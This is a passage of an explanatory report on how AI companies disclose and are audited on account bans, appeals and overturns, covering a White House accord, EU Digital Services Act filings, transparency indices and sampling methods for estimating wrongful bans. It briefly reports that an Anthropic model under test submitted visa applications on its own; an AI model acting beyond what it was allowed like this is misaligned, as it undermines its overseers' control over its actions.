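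- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they break into other systems
- an internal team that makes sure the controls work
- an external auditor or evaluator that independently assesses whether they work
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies acknowledged that turning the commitments into law later might make sense.

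The administration has nevertheless tried to sound stern. In October, after an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications, the government's AI task force told companies to report and fix such behaviour at once and warned that it would not tolerate delay, according to Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*. It also planned a channel for companies to alert the government to breaches and hacks. But the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. It has 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI.

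On December 3 the task force agreed on deadlines with the companies, including SpaceX, which owns xAI. By December 31, each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies also "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance, according to the White House, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

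A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor, even if the audit has not begun. Stan (2026) observed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditor has no deadline for finishing. The accord and the December statement also set no standard for the audit, no rule on what the auditor may see, no duty to publish the report and no penalty for missing a deadline. The auditor is supposed to assess whether the controls operate as intended, but the company decides what it intends, so weak controls could pass if they work as designed.

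Nobody accredits the auditors either. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that the accord does not define who may carry out an assessment, what makes an assessor independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a company's controls and then audit them, or agree to examine so little that a favourable report means almost nothing. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI audits and would probably gain from strict entry rules. But the trade groups that fought the Illinois audits made much the same point about the shortage of qualified auditors, and the claim is easier to believe because the two sides made it for opposite purposes. AI auditors have no equivalent of the public regulator that oversees American financial auditors. Under the December dates, companies had four weeks to hire an auditor, whereas Illinois gave its future auditors a year and a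 half to prepare.

### Bills in Congress

A federal law could make audits compulsory nationwide. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan have released the Great American AI Act, which De Mooy describes as combining transparency duties, independent audits and security testing for the most advanced models. It is still a discussion draft and has not been formally introduced, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). A separate proposal, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would require the Commerce Department to notify congressional leaders after it receives a report of a serious incident. This would inform more people in government but would not require an audit.

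The draft could also reduce what outsiders see because, for three years, it would override state laws that specifically regulate AI model development. If Congress passed it in 2027, that period would include the first Illinois audits, so the public would depend on whatever the federal audits revealed. A new Congress begins on January 3, 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then has to start again. California legislators opened a new session in December with bills that include independent oversight of frontier developers.

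### What the Digital Services Act requires

None of the rules so far would let a banned user find out how often the company reverses its bans. The EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, comes closest. Under Article 15, online services, except those run by small firms, must publish a report on their moderation at least once a year. The report must give the number of complaints made through the service's own complaints system, the grounds for them, the decisions, the number of reversals and the median time to a decision. It must also cover the service's use of automated moderation, with indicators of accuracy and the possible rate of error.

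A reader can calculate the overturn rate by dividing the reversals by the complaints decided. The median turnaround time can hide long delays, because it shows only that half of the cases took at least that long. A company that settles 600 complaints in a day and leaves 400 users waiting three months can truthfully report a median of one day.

The act also gives users more rights than the American laws do. A service that hosts users' material must normally explain why it removed an item or suspended an account. Online platforms must give users at least six months to complain, free of charge, and may not leave the decision on a complaint entirely to software. Users can also take a dispute with a platform to a certified outside body.

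Only some features of AI services clearly fall under these duties. The act regulates intermediaries, which carry or store material that other people supply. Its fuller duties apply to online platforms, which also spread that material to the public. A chatbot mostly writes its own text and shows it to one person, so a private conversation with Claude or ChatGPT does not make the service a platform. A store where users publish custom chatbots looks much more like a platform, as does a public feed of videos that users made with AI. Web search inside a chatbot may count as a search engine, which the act covers separately. Lawyers disagree about whether storing users' chats and files makes the rest of the service a host, which has lighter duties than a platform.

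Much of the misuse that leads to bans happens in private conversations. A company may report every complaint about its public video feed and none from people who lost their accounts over a private chat. AI companies have begun to file figures under the act, but readers first need to check which features those figures cover.

National regulators and the European Commission enforce the act, and fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover. Only platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must commission a yearly independent audit of their compliance, including their reporting.

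Some bans could still fall under the other rules. If a company's framework lists account bans among its safeguards against biological weapons, an Illinois auditor could examine whether the company imposes them. The auditor would have no duty, however, to ask whether a particular user deserved the ban. The table shows what each rule or pledge requires.

| Rule or pledge | What companies disclose, and to whom | Who checks | Penalty for a breach | Does it reach bans, revocations and appeals? |
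|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Framework and release reports to the public; incidents and internal risks to the state | Attorney general, with no routine audit | Up to $1 million per violation | No |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same as California | State oversight office and attorney general, with no routine audit | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | No |
| Illinois SB 315, audits from January 2028 | Much the same, plus a redacted audit report to the public and the audit report to the state | Independent auditor and attorney general | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Only bans that the framework lists as a safeguard |
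| EU AI Act and code of practice | Framework, model reports and incidents to the AI Office; some summaries to the public | AI Office, often with outside evaluators | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | No duty to report them |
| Executive Order 14409 | Early access to models for the federal government | Group led by the National Security Agency | None; voluntary | No published duty |
| White House accord | Audit findings to a board committee; nothing required for the public | Auditor that the company hires | None; voluntary | No |
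| EU Digital Services Act | Complaints, reversals and median decision time to the public | National regulators and the Commission; auditors for the largest services | Up to 6% of turnover | Bans and appeals, but only for the features it covers |

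## What companies publish about enforcement

Anthropic publishes worldwide totals of its bans every six months, although no law requires it to. It published the first totals in February 2025, covering the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025), and the latest on July 23, 2026, covering the first half of 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). In these totals, an overturn is an appeal that led Anthropic to reverse a ban.

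| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Overturns | Appeals per 100 bans | Overturns per 100 appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3 | 4.2 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1 | 2.9 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5 | 10.6 |

From late 2025 to early 2026, bans and appeals both grew nearly eightfold, but overturned bans grew about 25-fold. If appeals had succeeded at the earlier rate, Anthropic would have reversed about 13,000 bans instead of 42,000. Anthropic rounds its totals, but rounding can't explain the increase, because the true share of appeals that succeeded was between 3.1% and 3.4% in late 2025 and between 10.4% and 10.7% in early 2026.

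### Why the overturn rate may have tripled

Anthropic may have made more mistakes. It banned eight times as many accounts, and may have done so on weaker evidence, for example by lowering the threshold on a classifier. If so, one might expect a larger share of banned users to appeal, since innocent people have more reason to complain. The share hardly changed, which is weak evidence against this explanation. But if ten million of the 11.4 million bans fell on throwaway accounts whose owners never appeal, then more than a quarter of the other banned users appealed, and complaints from ordinary people rose sharply even though the overall share stayed steady.

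Anthropic's reviewers may also have become more generous. They would reverse more bans if they read each case more carefully or gave first offenders another chance, even if the original decisions were as good as ever. If they began reading more carefully, the old 3% is the worrying number, because it would mean that Anthropic had been turning away many people with good cases.

The kinds of ban may also have changed. In August, Anthropic (2025) still described bans as a response to breaches of the usage policy. By January, Anthropic (2026) also listed breaches of its terms of service and of its rules on which countries may use Claude. Some of these bans are probably easier to overturn than a ban for requesting malware, because a user who seemed to be in an unsupported country may be able to prove otherwise. If four-fifths of appeals in 2026 concerned the older kinds of ban and still succeeded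 3.3% of the time, while the other fifth concerned a new kind and succeeded 40% of the time, the overall rate would be 10.6% without any change in how well Anthropic handled the older kinds. The wider wording isn't proof of this, though, since it appeared half a year before the jump, alongside an overturn rate of 3.3%.

All three explanations could be true at once. Anthropic publishes a single total each for bans, appeals and overturns, so outsiders can't tell which explanations apply. A breakdown by type of violation would test only the last one. Someone would have to read the cases to tell mistakes from leniency.

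### What the totals leave out

Anthropic doesn't publish how long appeals take or how many are pending. It released the 2026 figures 23 days after the six-month period ended, so some appeals were probably still open. If 100,000 were, the overturn rate among decided appeals would be 14%, not 10.6%. Anthropic also doesn't say whether the 42,000 overturns all came from appeals filed in that period, or whether a user who appeals three times counts as one appeal or three.

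Counting repeat appeals can noticeably lower the share of appeals a company reports approving. Automattic, which owns the blogging site Tumblr, lists duplicates separately. It approved 3,488 user appeals, rejected 3,935 and classed 865 as duplicates. The approved appeals make up 42% of all those it received, or 47% if duplicates are excluded.

The totals cover only bans, not warnings or temporary suspensions, and they don't separately count users whom Anthropic refused entry to a gated access programme or removed from one. Without the number of active accounts, readers can't work out what share of users Anthropic bans. One person may hold many accounts, so 11.4 million bans could mean far fewer people.

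Anthropic could probably publish more detail about enforcement without helping attackers, because it already does so for child safety. In the first half of 2026 it made 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearing house for reports of child sexual exploitation. Of these, 12,614 came from matching images against known abuse images, 2,018 came from a classifier that looks for new ones, and 193 concerned matters such as grooming. Anthropic doesn't account for the other 254. Since it can divide these reports by detection method, it could presumably divide its bans by type of violation too.

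### What Anthropic and OpenAI file in Europe

The Digital Services Act requires companies to report some of the missing items, including how long complaints take, but only for the features it covers. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers the parts of Claude.ai that fall under the act, from May to December 2025. The written overview doesn't list those parts. It mentions blocking illegal web addresses in search and taking action against accounts, but doesn't make clear whether the report would include a ban over a private conversation.

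Anthropic publishes the numbers in a separate spreadsheet that follows the European Commission's template. The company says that the template doesn't always suit a service like Claude and that it supplied data where applicable and "reasonably practicable". An empty cell could therefore mean that a question didn't apply or that Anthropic had no convenient way to answer it. The jump in overturns came after December 2025, so no figure in this filing can explain it. The filing also covers only the EU and starts in the middle of one of Anthropic's usual half-years, so readers can't subtract its figures from the worldwide totals.

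OpenAI's filing seems to cover more. Its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* lists ChatGPT itself, ChatGPT's search feature, the catalogue of custom chatbots that users build, a developer forum and the video generator Sora 1. In its report for 2024, OpenAI said that the ChatGPT part covers accounts it closed because of their content. A European user who lost an account over a private chat may therefore appear in the figures.

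OpenAI also publishes its complaint data in spreadsheets, but readers need to know its counting rules to interpret them. It counts warnings as suspensions, so the number of suspensions overstates how many users lost access. If it removes an item and closes the account, it counts two actions.

The rule for median times is more troublesome. For a broad category, such as the protection of minors, OpenAI takes the median of each subcategory and then publishes the median of those medians, regardless of how many reports each subcategory contains. Suppose a category has three subcategories, with medians of 1, 2 and 100 hours. OpenAI would publish 2 hours, even if 98% of the reports were in the slowest subcategory. OpenAI discloses this method, and a careful reader can spot the problem in the subcategory figures, but someone who reads only the overall figure will miss it.

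OpenAI wrote in its 2024 report that human reviewers had typically confirmed the violations that led to account closures, that experts regularly check those reviewers' work, and that a person reviews each appeal against a closure. It also reported that a new version of the software that moderates custom chatbots had scored 42% better than the old one on an internal test. None of this is the error rate that the act requires. The 42% figure doesn't show how accurate the new version is, because it could describe a rise from 0.50 to 0.71 or one from 0.20 to about 0.28, which would still be a poor score.

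### The other companies' figures

Outside its European filings, OpenAI gives much less detail about bans than Anthropic does. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page has headline figures for the first half of 2026 on government requests for user data and on child safety, including 126,597 reports to NCMEC, but no worldwide totals for bans, appeals or overturns. Those totals are probably large, because ChatGPT's search feature alone averaged about 185.6 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to September 2026, according to OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* help page.

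The European filings from Google, Meta and Microsoft mostly cover older products. Google's *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025) covers Search, Maps, Play, Shopping and YouTube, but not the chatbot Gemini. Meta files for Facebook and Instagram, and Microsoft for Bing and LinkedIn. It is unclear whether any of the three publishes ban and appeal totals for its chatbot elsewhere. The social network X, which is part of the same business as xAI, reports on posts and accounts on X. No ban or appeal totals for xAI's chatbot, Grok, have been found.

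Outsiders can sometimes measure a company's responses themselves. In the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, researchers used the account of a 13-year-old in Ireland to send OpenAI 20 reports of harmful answers from ChatGPT in September 2025. After two weeks they had received one reply, which had taken seven days and didn't identify the report it was answering. The Center is a campaign group, the sample is small, and OpenAI may have acted on some reports without replying. The test also concerned reports about the chatbot's answers, not appeals against bans. But it was inexpensive and produced a response time that OpenAI hadn't published.

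### Comparisons with social media

Large online platforms reverse far more of their decisions than Anthropic does. The European Commission calculates that platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users have appealed internally since the act began to apply. *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, a blog's analysis of the filings for the second half of 2025, puts the figure for that period at 39% (17.7 million of 45.3 million decided complaints).

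Anthropic's rate isn't directly comparable with the platforms' rates, so the gap doesn't show that its bans are three or four times as accurate. Anthropic's rate covers only account bans, while the platforms' rates also cover removed posts, videos and product listings. The platforms' rates are based on decided complaints, but Anthropic publishes the number of appeals filed, not the number decided. The platforms' rates also vary so much that their average means little. YouTube reversed its decision in 9.6% of complaints, TikTok in 46.2% and the clothing retailer SHEIN in 93.5%. A shop that removes listings until sellers send missing documents will reverse most of those decisions, even though each removal may have been right.

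A platform can also influence who complains. In the same half-year, YouTube imposed about 1.5 million suspensions on users for making manifestly unfounded complaints. These suspensions could raise the overturn rate by discouraging hopeless appeals or lower it by deterring people with good cases, and the filings can't show which happened. Google Search reported 17.8 million complaints but no outcomes.

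Certified outside dispute bodies decided 7,770 cases in those six months and ruled against the platform in 85.5% of them. But users brought these bodies only about one case for every 3,000 complaints that platforms decided, and people with strong cases are more likely to bring them. The 85.5% figure is therefore weak evidence about the millions of complaints that went no further.

### Scores based on public documents

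Several studies try to compare companies more systematically by scoring what they publish. In 2024, Klyman counted the prohibitions in 30 usage policies. He credited a company with a prohibition only if its wording nearly matched the category, so a long list of specific bans scores higher than one broad rule. Only seven policies explicitly mentioned weapons, for instance, but others may forbid the same conduct under a general ban on illegal or harmful use. The counts measure how detailed the rules are, and a company with many rules may enforce few of them. Klyman also found that developers rarely disclose how they enforce their policies.

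*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined promises instead of rules. Sixteen companies had made eight commitments to the Biden administration in 2023 and 2024, on matters such as testing models for dangers and protecting them from theft. The researchers turned these into 30 yes-or-no questions and gave a company a point for each one if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what it promised. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%.

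A company can miss a point without having broken its promise. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on securing model weights, the files that contain a trained model, but a company with excellent security would also score zero if it kept that security secret. The companies had promised to report publicly on only some of these matters, so Wang and colleagues were partly scoring them on disclosures they hadn't promised to make. They justify this by arguing that a public promise is worth little if the public can't check it.

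Companies could also earn points too easily. Some got full marks for labelling AI-made images and sound because they had no models that make either. Meta's partnerships with child-safety groups earned it the point for protecting children, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Vague commitments made the scoring harder, and the two scorers initially disagreed on about a quarter of their judgments.

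One of the 30 questions bears closely on enforcement: whether the company gives its trust and safety team, which typically investigates misuse, enough resources or authority. Only Google and the start-up Inflection earned the point for this question. OpenAI and Anthropic missed it despite having the two highest overall scores.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the broadest of these studies, scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about how they build, test, release and monitor their models. Seven companies submitted reports on themselves. For the other six, including Anthropic and xAI, the researchers gathered public documents, using an AI agent to help search. Two people scored each answer separately and agreed 89% of the time, and each company could then dispute its scores. The average was 41 out of 100. IBM came first with 95, and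 xAI and the image company Midjourney tied for last with 14.

| Company | Transparency Index 2025, out of 100 | Index questions on usage policy, out of 5 | White House commitments, documents to end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | 5 | 80% |
| Google | 41 | 4 | 77% |
| OpenAI | 35 | 3 | 83% |
| Meta | About 30 | 2 | 67% |
| xAI | 14 | 3 | Did not sign |
| Microsoft | Declined to take part | Not scored | 73% |

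OpenAI leads the companies in the study of the White House commitments but trails Anthropic and Google in the index, largely because the two cover different subjects. A third of the index covers the data, computing power and other resources used to build a model, and OpenAI earned at most 3 of those 34 points. The White House commitments hardly mention these resources. Readers can learn little from either total about how OpenAI treats its users.

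The index's average fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, and Wan and colleagues conclude that transparency has deteriorated. They document some cases of companies disclosing less than before. AI21 Labs, for example, stopped disclosing how much computing and energy it had used to train its model. But only 9 of the 100 questions stayed the same. The researchers added 55 entirely new ones and deliberately made several of the old ones stricter. The list of companies changed too. Some of the 17-point fall must come from these changes, and the averages alone can't show how much.

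The five questions on usage policy matter most for enforcement. They cover who may use the model, what users may do with it, how the company enforces the policy, whether it publishes enforcement statistics and whether its rules differ between regions. All 13 companies got the points for permitted users and uses, so Meta, which scored 2, got none for explaining its enforcement or publishing statistics on it. Anthropic scored 5, including the point for statistics.

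A company earns that point by publishing figures, whatever they show. Anthropic would score the same with an overturn rate of 3%, 10% or 90%. The 2025 edition also dropped earlier questions about whether a company gives users reasons for its decisions and lets them appeal. In principle, a company could now score 5 out of 5 on usage policy while refusing to hear any appeals.

None of the three studies examined whether a particular ban was right, and they aren't fully independent of one another, since Klyman worked on all of them. He took a job at Google in October 2025 and, according to the index, left the project then, after its scores were final. IBM scored 95 for disclosure, but anyone can download the model that the researchers scored and run it on their own computers, where IBM can't enforce its rules by closing an account or blocking a request.

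Companies can also raise their scores by improving their disclosures, which is useful in itself but doesn't require them to change any decision about a user. After the researchers sent out their first results, companies clarified, corrected or added to their disclosures on about 19 questions each, and the average score rose by nearly 10 points. AI21 Labs gained 19 points.

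## The data a reviewer would need, and what it could prove

Anthropic publishes more about its bans than OpenAI does, but readers still can't tell from its totals whether it banned the right people. To check, a reviewer would ask for one row of data per decision, giving the date, the rule applied, who or what made the decision, and what happened afterwards. The reviewer could then recalculate every total the company publishes and work out many others. Someone would still have to read the conversations to judge whether each ban was right, but they could choose which ones to read from a complete list of decisions.

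This approach suits decisions about users. A reviewer would have to study each of the few major release decisions separately.

### The minimum dataset

Several groups have already worked out much of what to ask for. In 2018, human rights organisations and academics wrote the Santa Clara Principles for services that host users' posts, and they expanded them in 2021. Under the 2021 edition, companies should publish how many accounts they suspend, how many users appeal, and how many appeals succeed and fail, broken down by country and by the rule involved. They should also report separate appeal results for cases that software flagged first, and count the accounts they restored without an appeal after noticing their own mistake. Twelve large companies endorsed the first edition, but only Reddit had fully put it into practice by 2021, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation's *Santa Clara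 Principles Open Consultation Report* (2021).

Ranking Digital Rights' *G6(b). Process for content moderation appeals*, part of a scorecard for technology companies, has eleven questions about how appeals work, including whether a company discloses its time limits, the role of automation, and whether someone uninvolved in the original decision reviews the case. Companies earn credit for what they disclose, so a reviewer would have to check the same points in the case files to see whether the company does what it says.

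*Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) adapted this kind of reporting to AI. It proposes that developers report regularly on 100 points, including how often users break the usage policy and how accurately the company detects it. Social media companies had largely chosen their own figures, so they could report whatever made them look good. Bommasani and colleagues therefore want outsiders to specify the figures and companies to explain how they calculated each one. They also want a company that won't disclose something to keep the entry in its report and, when possible, give a reason.

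The Santa Clara Principles deal with posts and accounts, so they don't cover applications to gated access programmes. The minimum dataset for an AI company has to include those applications too.

| What the company records | What a reviewer could learn |
|---|---|
| Applications to each gated access programme, with approvals and refusals | How hard it is to get access, and for whom |
| Refusals, bans and revocations, by ground and version of the rules | Which rules the company enforces, and which it hardly uses |
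| Number of active accounts, and the age of each banned account | What share of ordinary users lose access |
| Whether software or a person decided | Whether automated decisions go wrong more often |
| Date of any notice, the rule it cited and how to appeal | Whether the user could have contested the decision |
| Appeals filed, decided and reversed, with the reason for each reversal | How often the company changes its mind, and whether it was correcting a mistake or being lenient |
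| Time from each application or appeal to a decision | How long the unluckiest users wait |
| Cases still open, with the date of filing | Whether a backlog is growing |
| Accounts restored without an appeal | Whether the company looks for its own mistakes |
| Repeat errors affecting the same user, or coming from the same classifier | Whether the company fixes the cause or only the individual case |

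Account age matters because one person with a script can open thousands of accounts. Skeadas, Ferentinos and colleagues argue in *Response to Meta's Account Disabling Policies Under Oversight Board Review* that established accounts run by real people should get human review before a permanent ban, but that platforms may have to close scripted accounts in bulk. A reviewer who sees only a combined total for both groups can learn little about how the company treats ordinary users.

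Data on repeat errors may be the most useful for improving decisions. If one faulty classifier caused 30,000 of Anthropic's 42,000 overturned bans, for example, fixing it would prevent most such mistakes. Anthropic could also look for people who were banned because of the same classifier but never appealed.

Some of these fields are easy to supply. The Irish mobile phone network 48 had no complaints about its moderation to report, but its European filing still has separate lines for decisions upheld, reversed and pending.

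### Why overturn rates mislead

Maynard, whose blog analysed the European filings, calls the reversal rate "the closest thing the DSA gives us to a self-graded error rate". Even if that is true, the reversal rate can be very far from the real error rate.

Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 11.4 million bans, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 overturns for the first half of 2026. The overturns equal 0.37% of the bans. At least that share of bans was wrong if every overturn corrected a mistake and applied to a ban from the same six months. Both conditions are doubtful because some overturns may have been acts of leniency or applied to earlier bans.

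The lower bound counts everyone who didn't appeal as rightly banned. If Anthropic was wrong about them as often as it was about the people who appealed, the error rate was 10.6%, or about 1.2 million wrongful bans.

Neither number is an estimate, because each depends on an untested assumption about the 11 million bans that nobody appealed. The missing fact is how many wrongly banned users appealed. If Anthropic reversed every mistaken ban that came to appeal, and no others, then

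share of bans that were wrong = 0.37% ÷ share of wrongly banned users who appealed

| Share of wrongly banned users who appealed | Wrongful bans | Share of all bans |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 42,000 | 0.37% |
| 50% | 84,000 | 0.74% |
| 10% | 420,000 | 3.7% |
| 3.5%, the same as for all banned users | 1.2 million | 10.6% |
| 1% | 4.2 million | 37% |

The true figure may well be below 10.6%, because innocent people have more reason to appeal than guilty ones. But it could be higher, because some innocent users never see a notice, can't follow the instructions or find it easier to open another account. Anthropic may also reject good appeals. If it accepted only half of them, every estimate of wrongful bans in the table would double.

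American health insurance provides a rare chance to compare appeals with an independent check. Private insurers run Medicare Advantage plans, an alternative to the government's own health cover for older people, and can refuse to approve or pay for treatment. *Medicare Advantage Appeal Outcomes and Audit Findings Raise Concerns*, a report by the US health department's Office of Inspector General, found that patients and healthcare providers appealed only 1% of refusals in 2014–16, and that insurers reversed 75% of the refusals appealed. The two calculations above would put the error rate for all these refusals at either 0.75% or 75%.

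The HHS Office of Inspector General later examined refusals directly. *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022) used a random sample of 250 refusals to approve treatment in advance and 250 refusals to pay for treatment already given, all from one week in June 2019 at 15 of the largest insurers. Medical coding experts reviewed every file, and doctors read the medical records in some of them. The office estimated that 13% of the refused requests for approval and 18% of the refused requests for payment had met the rules.

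For comparison, in 2018 insurers across the whole programme reversed 5.7% of all refused approvals and 0.46% of all refused payments after an appeal. The error rate in the sample of payments was therefore about 40 times the minimum implied by appeals. The true gap may be smaller, because the two figures cover different years and insurers, and because providers under contract with an insurer contest payments through a separate process. Even so, 0.46% was probably far below the true error rate.

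People may not appeal because nobody properly told them what had happened. In 2015, the agency that runs Medicare faulted 45% of the insurers' contracts it audited for refusal letters with incomplete or incorrect information. The dataset should therefore cover notices, because a company that sends vague ones may receive fewer appeals and so report fewer overturned decisions.

A high floor can still be strong evidence of a problem. In June 2024, patients and providers appealed 18% of insurers' refusals to admit patients to skilled nursing facilities and won 95% of those appeals, according to PALTmed (2026), an association for medicine in long-term care. Insurers therefore reversed about 17% of all their refusals, and might have reversed more if every refusal had been appealed.

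### Reading random cases again

An AI company could find its error rate in much the same way. A reviewer draws a random sample from all bans, whether or not the users appealed. People who had no part in the original decisions then read each conversation and the rules in force at the time, and judge whether the user broke them. They shouldn't know what the company decided, so the sample should include some accounts the company left open to keep them from knowing that every case ended in a ban.

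If they read 1,000 bans and find that 50 were wrong, the estimated error rate is 5%. The 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 1.4 percentage points

The true rate is therefore probably between 3.6% and 6.4%, or about 410,000 to 730,000 mistakes in 11.4 million bans. This range is wide, but much narrower than the one in the table above. The margin depends almost entirely on the size of the sample, so a company with ten times as many bans wouldn't need a larger sample. Halving the margin would require reading four times as many cases.

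A simple random sample may contain too few of the people who matter most. If ten million of the 11.4 million banned accounts were throwaways, only about 120 of the 1,000 cases would involve other accounts, and the margin of error for that group would be nearly 4 percentage points. The reviewer should therefore sample established accounts separately, and do the same for important grounds for bans, such as cyber misuse. The reviewer can then weight each group by its share of all bans to get an overall rate.

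The company also has to keep the conversations until the reviewer asks for them. Software could save the file of one in every 10,000 banned accounts at the time of the ban, which would have preserved about 1,140 cases in the first half of 2026. The staff who handle appeals shouldn't know which files the software saved.

Reading the files can also show why decisions go wrong. In the Medicare sample, some insurers applied medical criteria that Medicare's rules didn't contain, such as requiring an X-ray before a more advanced scan. Others said a request lacked documents when the medical records already in the file were enough to support it. A reviewer of an AI company's user bans might similarly find that staff had applied an unwritten rule or overlooked a user's explanation.

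### Looking for violations the company missed

Appeals can't reveal missed violations, so a reviewer has to look for them separately. Bommasani and colleagues point out that many violations may go undetected, and that nobody can tell how many from a count of the detected ones. They recommend copying social media companies that have people check a uniformly random sample of posts. An AI company could do the same with conversations it allowed.

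Suppose reviewers read 3,000 of these conversations and find no violations. If 0.1% of allowed conversations broke the rules, the chance of finding none would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. The reviewers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.1%.

An upper limit of 0.1% may be good enough for spam, but it isn't for help with a biological weapon. In a billion conversations, a rate just under 0.1% would mean nearly a million violations. To rule out a rate of one in a million, reviewers would have to read about three million conversations without finding a violation. The calculation assumes that they recognise every violation they read. If they recognise only half, finding none in 3,000 conversations puts the limit at 0.2%.

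To find rare and serious misuse, reviewers should take more cases from conversations that the company's classifiers scored just below the threshold. They can also send forbidden requests from test accounts and see whether the company notices. Neither method would reliably find a new kind of attack that the classifiers don't recognise and the reviewers haven't thought of. The sample should also include whole accounts, to catch misuse spread over many conversations.

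Companies' accuracy figures can give a false impression of how many violations they catch. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected the European filings of eight platforms for the second half of 2025. Facebook reported an accuracy of 100%, after rounding, for its automated moderation, but a recall (the share of violations that the software catches) of only 52%. Both figures can be true when violations are rare. If 100 of ten million posts break the rules, and the software catches 52 of them and wrongly flags 2 other posts, it classifies 99.9995% of posts correctly but misses nearly half the violations.

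YouTube reported a recall of 0.15% for users' content, which would mean that its software missed almost everything it was meant to catch. The figure is hard to interpret without an explanation of how YouTube calculated it. To measure recall, someone has to examine material that the software let through, so a company that checks only what its software flagged can't know how much it misses.

### How long people wait

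A security researcher who has lost access to a tool may get little use from a favourable decision three months later. A median decision time can hide such cases, especially when software rejects most appeals within minutes. In OpenAI's European filing, a median of "0 hours" means any time from 1 to 30 minutes.

A reviewer should therefore ask for the full distribution of waiting times, including the share of cases decided within a day, a week, a month and three months, and the longest waits. The figures should separate decisions by software from decisions by people. The reviewer should ask for the same figures on refused applications as on appeals, because a company can keep someone out just by never answering.

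Leaving out open cases distorts the figures even more. In the Center for Countering Digital Hate's test of OpenAI, the median wait for an answer was seven days, but only because the 19 unanswered reports weren't counted.

Suppose a company receives 1,000 appeals, decides the 400 easiest in two days and still hasn't decided the other 600 after 60 days. The median wait among decided appeals is two days, but most of the people who appealed have waited at least 60. If the company clears the backlog in the next reporting period, its published median will get much worse even though its service has improved, which gives it a reason to leave the old cases undecided.

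Grouping appeals by the date users filed them solves part of the problem. The company can report how many of January's appeals it had decided after 7, 30 and 90 days, and count the open ones as still waiting. Recent appeals won't have all three figures yet, but they still provide useful information. Medical researchers have the same difficulty when a trial ends while some patients are still alive, and they often use Kaplan–Meier estimation to handle it.

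Suppose a company received 100 appeals 30 days ago and another 100 ten days ago. It decided 40 from each group within ten days, then another 30 from the older group by day 30.

1. Ten days after filing, 120 of the 200 appeals, or 60%, were still open.
2. Of the 60 older appeals that were open at that point, 30, or 50%, were still open at day 30.
3. The estimated share still open after 30 days is 60% × 50% = 30%.

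This assumes the company will handle the newer appeals at the same pace as the older ones. If it had counted only the 110 appeals it had decided, it could have reported that 73% took ten days or less, when the real share of all appeals was 40%.

### Gaming the numbers

Once a regulator or customer judges a company by a number, the company's staff have a reason to improve the number rather than the decisions. They can lower the overturn rate by rejecting good appeals, and shorten the median wait by rejecting them quickly. They can also close an appeal as incomplete and make the user file again, which restarts the measured wait unless the data links the new appeal to the old one.

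A company can also lower its overall error rate by counting throwaway accounts. Suppose it wrongly bans 100,000 of 1.4 million established accounts, an error rate of about 7%. If it also correctly bans ten million throwaway accounts, the overall rate drops below 1%, although just as many innocent people have lost access. Separate figures for established accounts would show the 7% rate.

Random re-review protects against most of these tricks, because rejecting a good appeal doesn't remove the original mistake from the sample. It works only if the reviewer draws the sample and the staff can't tell which cases are in it. The list the sample is drawn from also has to be complete, which the reviewer can check against records the company keeps for other purposes, such as logs of closed accounts and cancelled subscriptions.

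The European filings show why this check is worth doing. Platforms report their moderation actions individually in a public database and as totals in their transparency reports. Trujillo and colleagues compared the two for actions that platforms took on their own initiative under their terms of service. Facebook's two counts differed by about 7%. But LinkedIn reported about 4 million actions in its totals and only 150,000 in the database, and YouTube, excluding advertisements, reported 30 million in its totals and 170,000 in the database. X reported nearly 21 million in its totals and none in the database.

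Different counting rules or poor coordination may explain these gaps. Trujillo and colleagues suspect that separate teams at X handle the two kinds of report. But readers who saw only one count would have had no reason to doubt that count.

### When reviewers disagree

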